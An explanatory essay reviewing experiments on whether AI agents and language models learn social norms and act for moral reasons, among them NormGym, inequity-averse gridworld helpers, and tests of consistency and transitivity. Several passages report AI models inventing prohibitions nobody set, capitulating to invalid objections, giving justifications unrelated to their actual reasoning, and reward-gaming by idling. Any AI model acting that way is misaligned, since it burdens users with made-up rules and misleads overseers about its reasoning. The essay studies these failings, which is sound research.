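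The NormGym test is meant to measure *normative competence*. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define this as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust. The agents in the berry world learned to do something like this for two fixed taboos over about a billion steps, but a newcomer has to do it quickly for a rule it has never encountered.

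### Fifty rules that nobody could look up

The newcomer joins a small grid world laid out as a café, with six to ten agents in all. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Each agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. Scripted planners control the other agents, nearly all of which follow a hidden rule. When an agent breaks the rule, a red cross visible to everyone appears on it for one step.

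Li and colleagues wrote 50 rules in four families:

| Family | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two consecutive turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Seats must fill up from left to right |

The rules are arbitrary because language models are trained on a lot of text about how people behave in cafés. A model that queued politely might only be repeating what it learned from that text. It could not have learned there that the queue in this café zigzags, so it has to learn the rule during the test.

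The newcomer has 200 steps to do so. After each step, a language model writes its best guess at the rule. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and test the model in three new episodes in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the rule, so an agent that walks straight to its goals will fail.

The newcomer's reward at each step is

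R = R_task − λω

where ω is 1 if the newcomer has just been sanctioned and 0 otherwise, and λ is 20. The task reward is 10 for each goal, minus 0.1 per step, and a collision loses the agent another 5. One violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals. The main measure is *joint success*, the share of tests in which the agent reaches both goals without a single violation. Task success ignores violations and gives half credit for reaching one goal.

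| Agent | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Deep Q-network, simple | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Deep Q-network, convolutional | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Best human attempts, 25 rules | 88% | 88% | 100% |

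GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it knew the rule, so its main difficulty was finding the rule rather than following it. The difference was largest in the queueing tests, where it succeeded 21 per cent of the time when it had to discover the shape of the queue and 92 per cent of the time when it had been told.

Li and colleagues based the human figure on the best of about four attempts at each rule, from fifty people who attempted two rules each. They wanted to confirm that people could solve the tests, and the figure confirms this for most of the rules. It does not show how an average person compares with Claude Opus 5.

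### A million steps in one café

The deep Q-networks most resemble the agents in earlier experiments. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as much experience as the language models had. One version was a simple network, and the other was convolutional, a design suited to spatial patterns. On new layouts, both fell to 2.0 per cent.

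The networks may have learned a policy for the café instead of a rule. Suppose nobody may leave by the left door. A network can comply by learning which way to walk from each square of the café, but that doesn't help it in a library. Claude Opus 5 has the rule as a sentence, so it can apply it wherever there is a left door. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, similarly argue that reinforcement learning agents in general learn how to behave but form no representation of the norm.

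This may well be true of the networks, but their scores are poor evidence for it. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the simple network reached both goals in every café test, but its task success on new layouts was only 23.7 per cent. It navigated new layouts so poorly that it would usually have failed there even if it had learned the rule perfectly. Each network had also trained on a single layout, so nothing in its training separated the rule from the position of the furniture.

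Compliance was also so low that it had little room to fall. The simple network's 8.0 per cent is 12 successes in 150 tests, all on access rules, and the version trained without penalties had 10. The penalties seem mostly to have taught the networks to stand still. Both kinds of network waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they waited the whole time. A single violation reduces the reward as much as waiting for 200 steps, so an agent that cannot work out the rule may do best by staying put, like the Pac-Man that never left its starting square.

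A better experiment would first train a network to find its way around many buildings, then introduce a rule in one of them. If the network still navigated the other buildings but broke the rule in them, this would be good evidence that it had learned a local habit.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues used a language model to score how close each written guess came to the true rule. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the rule and being punished for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply.

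In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without sanction. The model did not revise this rule until one of its own moves was penalised. Most human participants, in contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

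Some of this asymmetry may come from how the models received the evidence. The newcomer read about its own sanctions in the prompt and had a record of them in its memory, but it saw another agent's sanction only as a red cross in a picture. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own mistakes for that reason alone. Li and colleagues could check this by describing everyone's sanctions in words.

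Compliance can also be weak evidence because, as Malle and colleagues point out, there is usually nothing to see when people obey a prohibition. But this does not justify the 173 moves, since each contradicted the model's beliefs.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the rules and tested it in the café on the other 17. The best training combined two exercises: choosing a permitted action, and judging whether another agent's move broke the rule. Joint success rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or 7 tests out of 51, while neither exercise alone raised it above 2 per cent. On unfamiliar rules, the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53 to 84 per cent. But it did not apply this skill when it had to discover a rule for itself, and its guesses still barely changed after it watched other agents.

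### Copying the quirks as well

An agent could also succeed by copying whatever everyone else does, without working out which behaviour the community enforces. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody punished, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight rules, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, and in one it took the pauses as evidence of a system of queueing and right of way.

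This is reasonable evidence that the model had found the real rules. It is weaker evidence that the model ignored the habit, because only breaking the real rule counted as a violation. A model that copied the pauses would have arrived later but could still have received full marks.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) measured copying directly in *Reading the Room* and found a lot of it. Their newcomer is a language model that joins a group discussing difficult exam questions. The members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answer "No response." A second model edits the newcomer's messages to help it fit in. When individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomers that followed the rule best tended to copy the most quirks.

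Copying everything is sensible if it has no drawback, since the newcomer cannot be sure which feature the group cares about. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback by limiting answers to 200 words and giving members quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback, but the models did not become more selective. With the strongest editing model, both the newcomer's accuracy and its rule-following fell by more than half.

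The two studies used different models and different sanctions. A red cross appears at the exact step where an agent broke the rule, whereas "No response" could be a reaction to anything in the message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sanctions are unusually clear. The models might do worse than their NormGym scores suggest in an office or a care home, where people may show disapproval only by staying silent or cancelling a lunch.

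### Assuming that there is a rule

An agent can learn much more from watching others if it starts by assuming that they share some rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that make this assumption. Each agent has a list of 68 possible norms and considers every one of them unlikely at first. It can also plan, so it can predict what others would do with or without each norm. It then updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule:

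P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

Behaviour that goes against an agent's own interests is especially informative. Suppose a newcomer to the café thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rule forbids entering a marked zone. If the zone is out of the way, agents with no such rule might enter it on one trip in ten, so seeing one agent stay out raises the probability only to about 5.5 per cent. If the zone lies on the shortest route, agents with no such rule might enter it on nine trips in ten. One detour now raises the probability to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 84 per cent, even though the newcomer has not seen anyone break the rule.

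Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a world where agents gather apples beside a river that needs regular cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as keeping off apples in other agents' territory. A learner watched them and became confident of most of the norms within 300 steps, without any sanctions. It did not learn that farmers must give the cleaner apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand them over, which was hard, and the learner often concluded that farmers had no such duty.

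The learner also inferred many norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had inferred were real, or about four out of thirteen. For example, it sometimes inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The agents never moved at that level of pollution, but only because they never let the river reach it.

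Claude Opus 5 had a similar fault in NormGym. Of the separate rules in its final guesses, 43 per cent had no basis in the true rule or the instructions. Joint success does not directly penalise this, because an agent that obeys three imaginary rules as well as the real one still gets full marks if it reaches its goals. A care-home robot that invented prohibitions could be a nuisance, and could do more harm if it began to enforce them.

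The Bayesian learner had a great deal of help in learning within 300 steps what another agent failed to learn in a million. Its list of possible rules already included the right ones, and it had an accurate model of how the world worked and how others planned. A language model has to generate the rule without such a list, and a deep Q-network starts with neither a list nor a model of the world. The comparison shows how valuable this knowledge is, but it doesn't show how an agent could acquire it.

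Agents that assume they share rules can come to share them by acting on that assumption. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents, each tried out norms that it thought might exist. The others took this as evidence, and eventually all three agreed on a set of norms, many of them silly rules. The designers had given the agents a motive to follow any norm they believed in, and nobody punished violations, so in this report's terms the result is a shared regularity. Malle and colleagues do not think a norm needs sanctions, but they do require that people demand compliance from one another, which these agents did not do.

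### Separate seats for orange shirts

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield and her colleagues distinguish normative competence from *normative compliance*. A competent agent pursues its goals while anticipating and avoiding sanctions, whereas a compliant agent keeps to the rules even when nobody would punish it for breaking them. They measure compliance by *sanction regret*, the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those of an established member, whether or not anyone punishes them. NormGym cannot separate competence from compliance because it punishes every violation with a red cross. An agent that would jump the queue when nobody was looking could therefore score as well as one that never would.

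Even perfect compliance would not make an agent moral. The essay compares compliance to the philosopher Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer who judges whether an act deserves blame, even if nobody blames it. But the standard for sanction regret is the community's own classification. In a community that punished people for helping outcasts, an agent with no sanction regret would never help one.

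One of NormGym's rules allows agents to share a marked zone only if their shirts are the same colour, and three others give each colour its own seats. These rules are harmless on a grid, but in a human café they would be segregation. Vinitsky and colleagues note that real norms can unfairly discriminate against classes of people. NormGym gives an agent the same credit for learning where agents in orange shirts must sit as for learning to queue in a zigzag, and an agent that understood the seating rule but refused to follow it would fail.

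Hadfield might reply that there is no independent standard the test could use. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield says human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", meaning they are features of how a group interacts. This may be a good description of how values persist, but someone who objects to separate seating in a café where everyone else accepts it is departing from the equilibrium and may still be right. The Knight essay leaves some room for such a person, because it says a competent agent should be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. NormGym does not test this, and an agent could get a perfect score while being indifferent to whether the rule it had learned was cruel.

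## Helping at a rising cost: testing whether an agent acts for the right reason

An agent can learn every rule in a café without caring whether anyone there gets hurt. One way to test for such care is to make good behaviour require a sacrifice and see how long it lasts. People judge each other this way, and think less of a friend who helps only when it is easy. The philosopher Julia Haas helped bring this kind of test to reinforcement learning, after asking how an agent could come to value fairness.

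### Learning the price of an unfair offer

In 2020 Haas proposed "moral gridworlds", small environments where agents learn to value fairness as they learn to value anything else. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* presents the same idea and suggests using the principles of reinforcement learning to study human moral thinking, then using the results to design artificial systems. The proposal draws on a view of the mind as evaluative. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* suggests that if evidence supports this view, researchers can revisit old assumptions about whether artificial agents could have moral cognition.

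In Haas's main example, an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse very unequal offers, even though they lose money by refusing.

Suppose the players are dividing ten coins. Responders always accept an offer of five, but accept an offer of two only 40 per cent of the time. Offering five earns the proposer five coins, while offering two earns 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average. An agent that learns only from profit will therefore offer half. An agent whose reward also includes fairness will do the same, so we cannot tell them apart from this game alone.

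The difference should appear if responders can no longer refuse. The profit-seeking agent can then keep all ten coins, while the other still has a reason to share. But a profit-seeking agent that could not detect the change would keep offering half out of habit, and an observer might mistake this for fairness.

### A tall agent, a short agent and a desert

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) begins with a similar puzzle about people. Someone volunteers at a charity, perhaps to help the community or to impress a date. Asking the volunteer may not help, because people can lie about their motives or not know them. An experimenter could instead send the date to work elsewhere, or lengthen the shifts, and see whether the volunteer stays.

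Mao and colleagues, who include Haas, built a version of this test for deep reinforcement learning agents. They modelled it on experiments in which toddlers put aside a toy to fetch something for an adult. Two agents gather fruit from trees and shrubs, and each lacks something the other has:

| | Tall agent | Short agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can pick from | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only, with a 30 per cent chance of success |
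| Can digest | Red and yellow fruit | Yellow fruit only |
| Can distinguish | Trees from shrubs | Red fruit from yellow |

The tall agent can feed itself, but the short agent often needs help. The tall agent cannot see which fruit is yellow, so it has to learn this from what the short agent tries to pick. Mao and colleagues count it as helping when the short agent fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks and drops it, and the short agent then eats it.

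Helping requires a sacrifice from the tall agent when a desert separates the two kinds of fruit, with yellow at the top of the map and red at the bottom. Nothing grows in the desert, so the agent cannot eat while crossing it. The wider the desert, the more eating time the agent gives up to help.

The tall agent's motive to help comes from *inequity aversion*, an idea from economics. People may dislike having less than others, and they may also dislike having more. Mao and colleagues used only the dislike of having more, and gave the tall agent this reward:

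r′ = r − β × max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

Here r is the reward from the fruit the tall agent eats. The terms with a tilde are running totals of what each agent has eaten recently. At each step, a running total shrinks to 97.5 per cent of its previous value and then gains any new reward. The weight β sets how much the tall agent loses for being ahead. If the tall agent's total is 6 and the other agent's is 2, the gap is 4, so the tall agent loses 3 points per step with a weight of 0.75, 2 points with 0.5, and 1 point with 0.25.

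Mao and colleagues trained one tall agent with each of these weights and called the agents A, B and C. The short agents had no such term and learned only from their own fruit. The deserts were 0 to 15 squares wide in training and 0 to 20 in testing, so some test deserts were wider than any the agents had met.

The agents' networks were fixed during the tests, but each agent had a memory that let it adapt to what it found. It could therefore respond to a new cost, unlike the proposer who offers half out of habit.

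The agents helped less as the desert grew. Agent A consistently helped more than agent B as the cost rose, while agent C did not help at all once there was a cost. By the measure Mao and colleagues propose, this is the first piece of evidence that A behaved more morally than B, and B more morally than C.

### The missing half of the experiment

The measure has two criteria. The more moral agent should be less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant, such as helping, and it should adapt to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral. Without the second criterion, an agent that never changes its behaviour for any reason would appear highly moral.

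Mao and colleagues tested only the first criterion. They say they therefore cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition, because A may simply be inflexible. They think the agents would probably act the same way without the short agent. An agent that kept picking and dropping fruit when nobody was there to receive it would not be helping.

A neutral task would need careful design. Suppose the tall agent could also cross the desert to collect shiny stones. If the reward for the stones were tiny, the agent would soon stop, and if it were huge, the agent would cross any desert in the test. The comparison would then mostly reflect the size of that reward. A fairer test would match the two tasks so that the agent did them equally often when there was no desert, and then widen the desert for both.

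### Recovering the weight

The order of the three agents is what we would expect from their rewards. Suppose a helping trip reduces the gap between the running totals by 20, summed over later steps. The trip is then worth 15 points to agent A, 10 to B and 5 to C. If each square of desert reduces the tall agent's reward from eating by 1 point, A should stop helping when the desert is wider than 15 squares, B when it is wider than 10 and C when it is wider than 5. The slope of the curve therefore largely reflects the weights the designers chose.

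The experiment is still useful. The agents had to learn what the short agent needed and cope with unfamiliar deserts. Mao and colleagues already knew the agents' motives, so they could check whether the test put the agents in the right order. The result suggests that it can. But with only one agent at each weight, some of the difference between A and B could be an accident of training, so several agents at each weight would make this a better check.

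The formula also gives a reason to doubt that the weight measures concern for the short agent, because the tall agent can close the gap by eating less as well as by helping. A fruit worth 1 point raises the tall agent's running total by 1 immediately, by 0.975 a step later, and so on, adding up to 40. If the tall agent stays ahead throughout, eating that fruit eventually loses agent A 30 points and even agent C 10, without discounting. Unless it discounts the future heavily, an agent that is ahead does better to stop eating until its partner catches up.

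Helping then has a selfish use, because every fruit the short agent eats lets the tall agent eat more without a penalty. If the tall agent eats less than its partner, the penalty is zero and its partner's hunger doesn't affect its reward. Counting how much each tall agent ate would show whether it was sharing or fasting.

Knowing where the agents spent their time would also be useful. The tall agent can digest both kinds of fruit, so it could settle on the yellow side, beside the short agent, and help without crossing the desert. It would then appear insensitive to the cost of helping because it had avoided that cost.

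### Compulsive helpers and sensible quitters

Mao and colleagues borrowed part of their method from research on animals. In one common design, an animal has to work harder for each reward, for example by pressing a lever 2 times, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. The point at which it gives up measures how much it wants the reward, but not why. The desert experiment has the same limitation.

The volunteer example combines two changes that test different things. Sending the date away removes a selfish reason for volunteering, so it tests what kind of motive the volunteer has. Longer shifts test only how strong the motive is. Suppose a sincere volunteer will work up to four hours, while a lovesick one will work six as long as the date is there. Longer shifts would make the lovesick volunteer look more moral. In the experiment, the desert corresponds to the longer shifts, but nothing corresponds to sending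 the date away.

An agent that helps compulsively could also pass the test. In the animal research, persistence is a sign of habit, because habits continue when they no longer bring anything worthwhile, whereas purposive actions stop. The second criterion would exclude an agent that is rigid about everything, but not one that is rigid only about helping. Someone who feels compelled to pick up whatever other people drop might keep doing so even if they lost a lot by it, while still making sensible decisions about shopping. The kindness agent in the prisoner's dilemma was like this, since its reward for cooperating did not depend on payoffs.

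An experimenter could detect a compulsion by varying how much help is needed as well as how much the helper gives up. For example, the experimenter could give the short agent plenty of yellow fruit, or make it ill so that fruit harmed it. An agent that helped because its partner was hungry should stop in both cases.

A good agent could also fail the test. Suppose that on each trip the short agent gains two fruits and the tall agent loses one fruit for every four squares of desert. A tall agent that counts both agents' fruit equally will help until the desert is eight squares wide and then stop. If it continued at 20 squares, it would give up five fruits to deliver two. The first criterion favours the agent that continues, although a utilitarian would say it was wasting food.

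Mao and colleagues accept that even a sincere volunteer will eventually respond to rising costs. But their criterion sets no point at which stopping becomes reasonable, so less sensitivity to cost always counts in an agent's favour. Setting one would require deciding how much one agent owes another, which a purely behavioural measure cannot settle. The comparisons Mao and colleagues hope to make between agents and people would face the same problem, because the experimenter would have to decide how many squares of desert are as great a sacrifice for the tall agent as giving up a toy is for a toddler.

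### When the answers are already in the training data

The designers of the tall agent knew exactly what it was rewarded for. A language model's motives are much harder to identify, because it learns from an enormous amount of text, including much of what people have written about right and wrong. In 2026 Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether such models have moral competence, in which they identify three difficulties.

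One is the facsimile problem, that a model may only be imitating moral reasoning. The standard moral tests cannot rule this out because, according to the UAB Reporter, models have in effect already been exposed to them and to the experts' commentary. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model cannot pass just by predicting what the tester wants to hear. One example is an unusual case about artificial insemination and complicated family relationships, which a model is unlikely to have encountered.

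Another difficulty is that only some features of a situation should affect the answer, as in May's example of the surprise party. The question's format should not affect it, but researchers have found models that give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple choice or asks for a brief answer in the model's own words.

The remaining difficulty is pluralism, which two accounts of the roadmap describe differently. The UAB Reporter stresses that norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so people in different places may need different tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* stresses that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable one. Together, these two kinds of variation make inconsistent answers hard to interpret. If a model advises one person to live with their elderly parents and another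 to move out, it may have no settled view, or it may be taking account of what each family expects. A tester cannot count the inconsistency as a failure without knowing which differences between the families ought to matter.

### Finding what matters in a long story

Most moral tests make the task easier for the model. A typical story omits irrelevant details, like the weather or the furniture, and uses words such as "steal" that already indicate what is wrong. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested models without this help.

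Six language models and some members of the public analysed 12 published stories. They had to identify the morally relevant features, say how much each mattered and why, reach a judgement, and note what further information would help. Other members of the public then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of these tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

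Kilov and colleagues then used 12 new stories with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than the human respondents at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had done better than people on the published stories, now did worst.

This supports the suspicion that familiar tests make models look better than they are, but the effect was modest. Converted into probabilities, the published estimates imply that an assessor would have preferred Claude's list of relevant features to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. Much newer models may also do better. The assessors' judgements are also open to doubt, because they rated professional philosophers no higher than other people. This could mean that philosophers have no special skill at this, or that the assessors could not recognise it.

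### Consistent agents and stubborn ones

A competent agent should at least be consistent, and researchers can test this without deciding which answers are right. Libert and colleagues, whose study showed that rewording can strongly affect a model's choices, put nine models in three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitors an industrial site where a leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. In the second, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a financial company's assistant about its data policies, and the company would rather the assistant sent a link than answered directly.

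Each situation came in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Libert and colleagues then combined four measures into one score:

C = (S × M × D × P)^¼

S is high if rewording makes little difference. M is high if the model's choices move in one direction, or stay the same, as the situation becomes more serious. D is high unless the model chooses almost at random. P measures how well the model handles versions in which everyone involved, including those in authority, agrees on what to do. Guessing gives a P of zero, and negative values count as zero.

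Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Success in one job was a poor predictor of success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data policies.

This score can detect a complete compulsion, which the desert test could not. A model that intervened in every version of the leak would have perfect values for S, M and D. But in half of the clear cases everyone agrees that it should not intervene, so P and the overall score would both be zero.

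A model that is merely stubborn scores much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered the customer's question about data policies directly. It sometimes did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Its P of 0.43 means it chose correctly in about 72 per cent of the clear cases, where guessing would get 50. It still scored 0.81 overall, the highest of the nine models in that job.

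Libert and colleagues warn that training models on the score could make them rigid, because holding a firm preference may be the easiest way to raise three of the four measures. They recommend using the score to check models, not to reward them. The score also does not require a model to respond to moral stakes when the right choice is disputed, because a model that never changes its choice still gets full marks for M.

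### Ranking seven kinds of wrong

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a more basic kind of consistency. Suppose a model judges hitting someone to be worse than damaging a temple, damaging the temple worse than betraying a friend, and betraying the friend worse than hitting someone. No ranking fits these judgements, so the model cannot have derived them from one. Judgements without such circles are called *transitive*.

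Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short descriptions and asked which act was morally worse. Each act broke one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or avoiding physical harm. Comparing each principle with every other takes 21 pairs. The researchers repeated these comparisons at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of judgements per model, or 60 in all. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer.

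| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows with a probability of at least 50 per cent in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| The same, with a probability of at least 90 per cent | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings, each transitive | 13 of 60 |

The first row is a stronger result than it looks, because if a model chose at random in each pair, all 21 preferences would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 times (7!/2²¹). The models' judgements therefore had a good deal of structure. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90 per cent standard in six.

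But the structure often depended on which description came first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the circles in the model's judgements. In one set, reversing the order moved physical harm from worst of the seven wrongs to second from last in Grok's ranking, a change that is hard to explain on moral grounds.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. They call this an artefact, because the models' averaged rankings often matched none of their individual sets. A more charitable interpretation is that each model has a moral ranking hidden by a bias towards whichever option comes first. If a model slightly prefers one answer, by 60 to 40, and the bias shifts this by 30 points, it will give that answer 90 per cent of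 the time in one order and 30 per cent in the other, and the average will recover the underlying 60. Even so, someone who asks the model for advice will usually ask once, in one order, so the bias will still affect the answer.

The models also had to answer without reasoning first, because the researchers took the probabilities from the first word of the answer. People give less consistent answers when they have no time to think, and a model might do better if it could reason first. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, failing a test does not prove that a capacity is absent. For example, a child may fail a test of whether they understand other people's beliefs because they misunderstood the question.

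Passing a transitivity test would not prove much either. A model that always ranked the longer description as worse would be perfectly transitive, but its rankings would have no moral basis. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of competence.

### Asking the model to defend itself

A tester can also question a model's reasons directly. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 difficult dilemmas without telling them which answers were acceptable. Another model identified the type of argument each had used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For example, a model that had argued from the consequences of an act might have to say how likely those consequences were. Two language models judged whether the answers to these questions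 were believable, relevant and sufficient.

Henselmans and colleagues expected a model that merely imitated moral reasoning to fail when someone challenged individual steps in that reasoning. The models mostly withstood these challenges, scoring well above the minimum on every measure. This is evidence against the crudest version of the facsimile problem, in which a model produces a plausible verdict without any reasoning to support it.

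It is weaker evidence against a better imitation, because a model could also have learned the usual objections and replies from the same text as the moral arguments. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested, and may have rated answers like their own too highly.

The study also compared the reasoning a model produced before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. For every model the researchers could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas. A model might reason from the likely consequences and then defend its choice by appealing to a rule. Some of these differences may reflect how the judge sorted the arguments, and for two models the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning. A person can also have more than one good reason for a choice. But a tester who read only the justifications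 would sometimes be examining an argument that played no part in the decision.

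## From trained behaviour to moral conclusions: the arguments compared

An agent's behaviour and the reasons it gives do not directly show whether it understands a norm. Conclusions about moral competence, human psychology or what people ought to do require further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises. The table shows what eight of the experiments can contribute.

| Experiment | Source of the moral content | What the agents learned | Test outside training |
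|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley votes | Scores the researchers gave to outcomes under two theories | How to get each theory's preferred outcome | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma pairs | Reward formulas based on moral theories | Mostly to cooperate | None, since each agent kept its training partner |
| Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma | Similar formulas | To cooperate, or not to betray cooperators | Four other games |
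| Jiminy Cricket | Everyday scenarios with moral judgements attached | To score points while a separate model blocked immoral commands | The separate model had not trained on the games |
| Pac-Man rulebooks | Rules and definitions the researchers wrote | To avoid ghosts, or to give up a turn after eating one | None beyond new games in the same mazes |
| Berry taboos | Taboos, marks and a reward for punishing | To avoid taboo berries and punish marked agents | Agents alone in a room with a berry or a marked agent |
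| Tall and short agents | A penalty for having more than a partner | To pick fruit for the partner | Wider deserts |
| NormGym | Fifty arbitrary rules | To guess and follow a hidden rule | New buildings |

In all eight studies, the researchers decided in advance what would count as acting well. The closest to an exception is the study by Vinitsky and colleagues, whose agents settled among themselves what to punish but had a built-in motive to follow their group.

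### From good behaviour to moral competence

The argument for competence has three premises:

1. The agent reliably does what a moral norm requires.
2. The best explanation is that it has grasped the norm.
3. An agent that grasps a moral norm and acts on it is morally competent.

Reliability takes more than a good record. Graff (2024) points out that a system may have done the right thing so far by luck, because its other aims happened to coincide with what morality required. A competent system would also do the right thing in situations it has not met. Past cases alone cannot show that it would, because any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos, reaches 1,000 and carries on with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is still following the same rule. Neural networks make comparable mistakes.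 One network correctly identified a picture of a panda, but called it a gibbon after the picture was changed too slightly to matter to a person.

Graff argues that people mostly avoid such mistakes because they share a biology and an upbringing. An adult who tells a child not to hit can add "How would you feel?", and the child already knows what being hit is like. A network in training may receive only a label or a number.

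Graff argues that moral situations are harder to write down than pictures, so training on more examples may not work as well as it has for pictures and language. For example, if an elderly patient refuses his medicine, a care robot may have to decide whether to tell his family. The answer depends on whether he can still make his own decisions and whether his relatives are concerned or merely overbearing, which may show only in their tone of voice or in years of shared history. Graff therefore doubts that machines will become fully competent, but thinks they could be reliable in restricted areas, such as distributing medical resources within one hospital.

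Graff says that people can correct each other by explaining what was wrong, whereas correcting a network requires retraining it. This part of the case is dated, because users can now explain a moral mistake to a language model, and it can reply with reasons. But a model's agreement does not always show understanding. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, cites a 2023 experiment in which language models often gave up correct answers when users objected, even when the objections were invalid. Newer models may be steadier, but a tester would still have to check that a model resists bad corrections as well as accepting good ones.

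Even perfectly reliable behaviour would have several possible explanations, because many reward functions can produce it. The delivery robot may keep to the pavement because it loses 2 for entering the flower bed or, as in the earlier example, because there are coins on the pavement. With no penalty and a coin worth 1 in each of the two bottom corners, the pavement route is worth 7.29 + 1 + 0.81 = 9.10, while the route through the flowers is worth 9. A reward of zero for everything would also be consistent with the pavement route, since it makes every route equally good.

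The robot could even earn a reward for stepping on the flowers and still avoid them. Attach any number Φ to each square, with 0 for the door, and add this to the reward for each move from square s to square s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole route, these additions cancel, apart from −Φ for the starting square, which is the same whatever the robot does, so the best route stays the best. Suppose Φ is 5 for the flower bed and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty of 2 still applies. Entering the flowers now earns −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5, and moving from there to the door earns 10 − 5 = 5. The short route is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, as before, and the pavement route is still better at 7.29. Someone who knew only the robot's route could not tell whether stepping on the flowers brought a loss of 2 or a gain of 2.5.

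Experiments can rule out some of these explanations, for instance by removing the coins. But rearranging the grid would never reveal which numbers Φ the designer had added, because they cancel on every route. This matters a good deal for the claim that behaviour reveals what an agent values, though hardly at all for anyone who cares only about behaviour.

The designers know the reward, but they cannot tell from it alone what the agent learned. Gemma earned the same reward in training whether it maximised the total or always cooperated, and only a different game could distinguish the two.

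A simpler explanation of good behaviour is that the designers rewarded it. Pac-Man could have learned to hunt ghosts if Neufeld's definitions had counted that as benevolent. This is a strong objection to the claim that an agent discovered a moral norm, but a weaker one to the claim that it grasped one, because children also get most of their norms from other people. A child who has learned not to hit and also refuses to trip someone up has understood something, whoever taught the rule. An agent's competence therefore depends less on who wrote the norm than on whether the agent can apply it to a kind of case that its training left out.

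### A number in place of reasons

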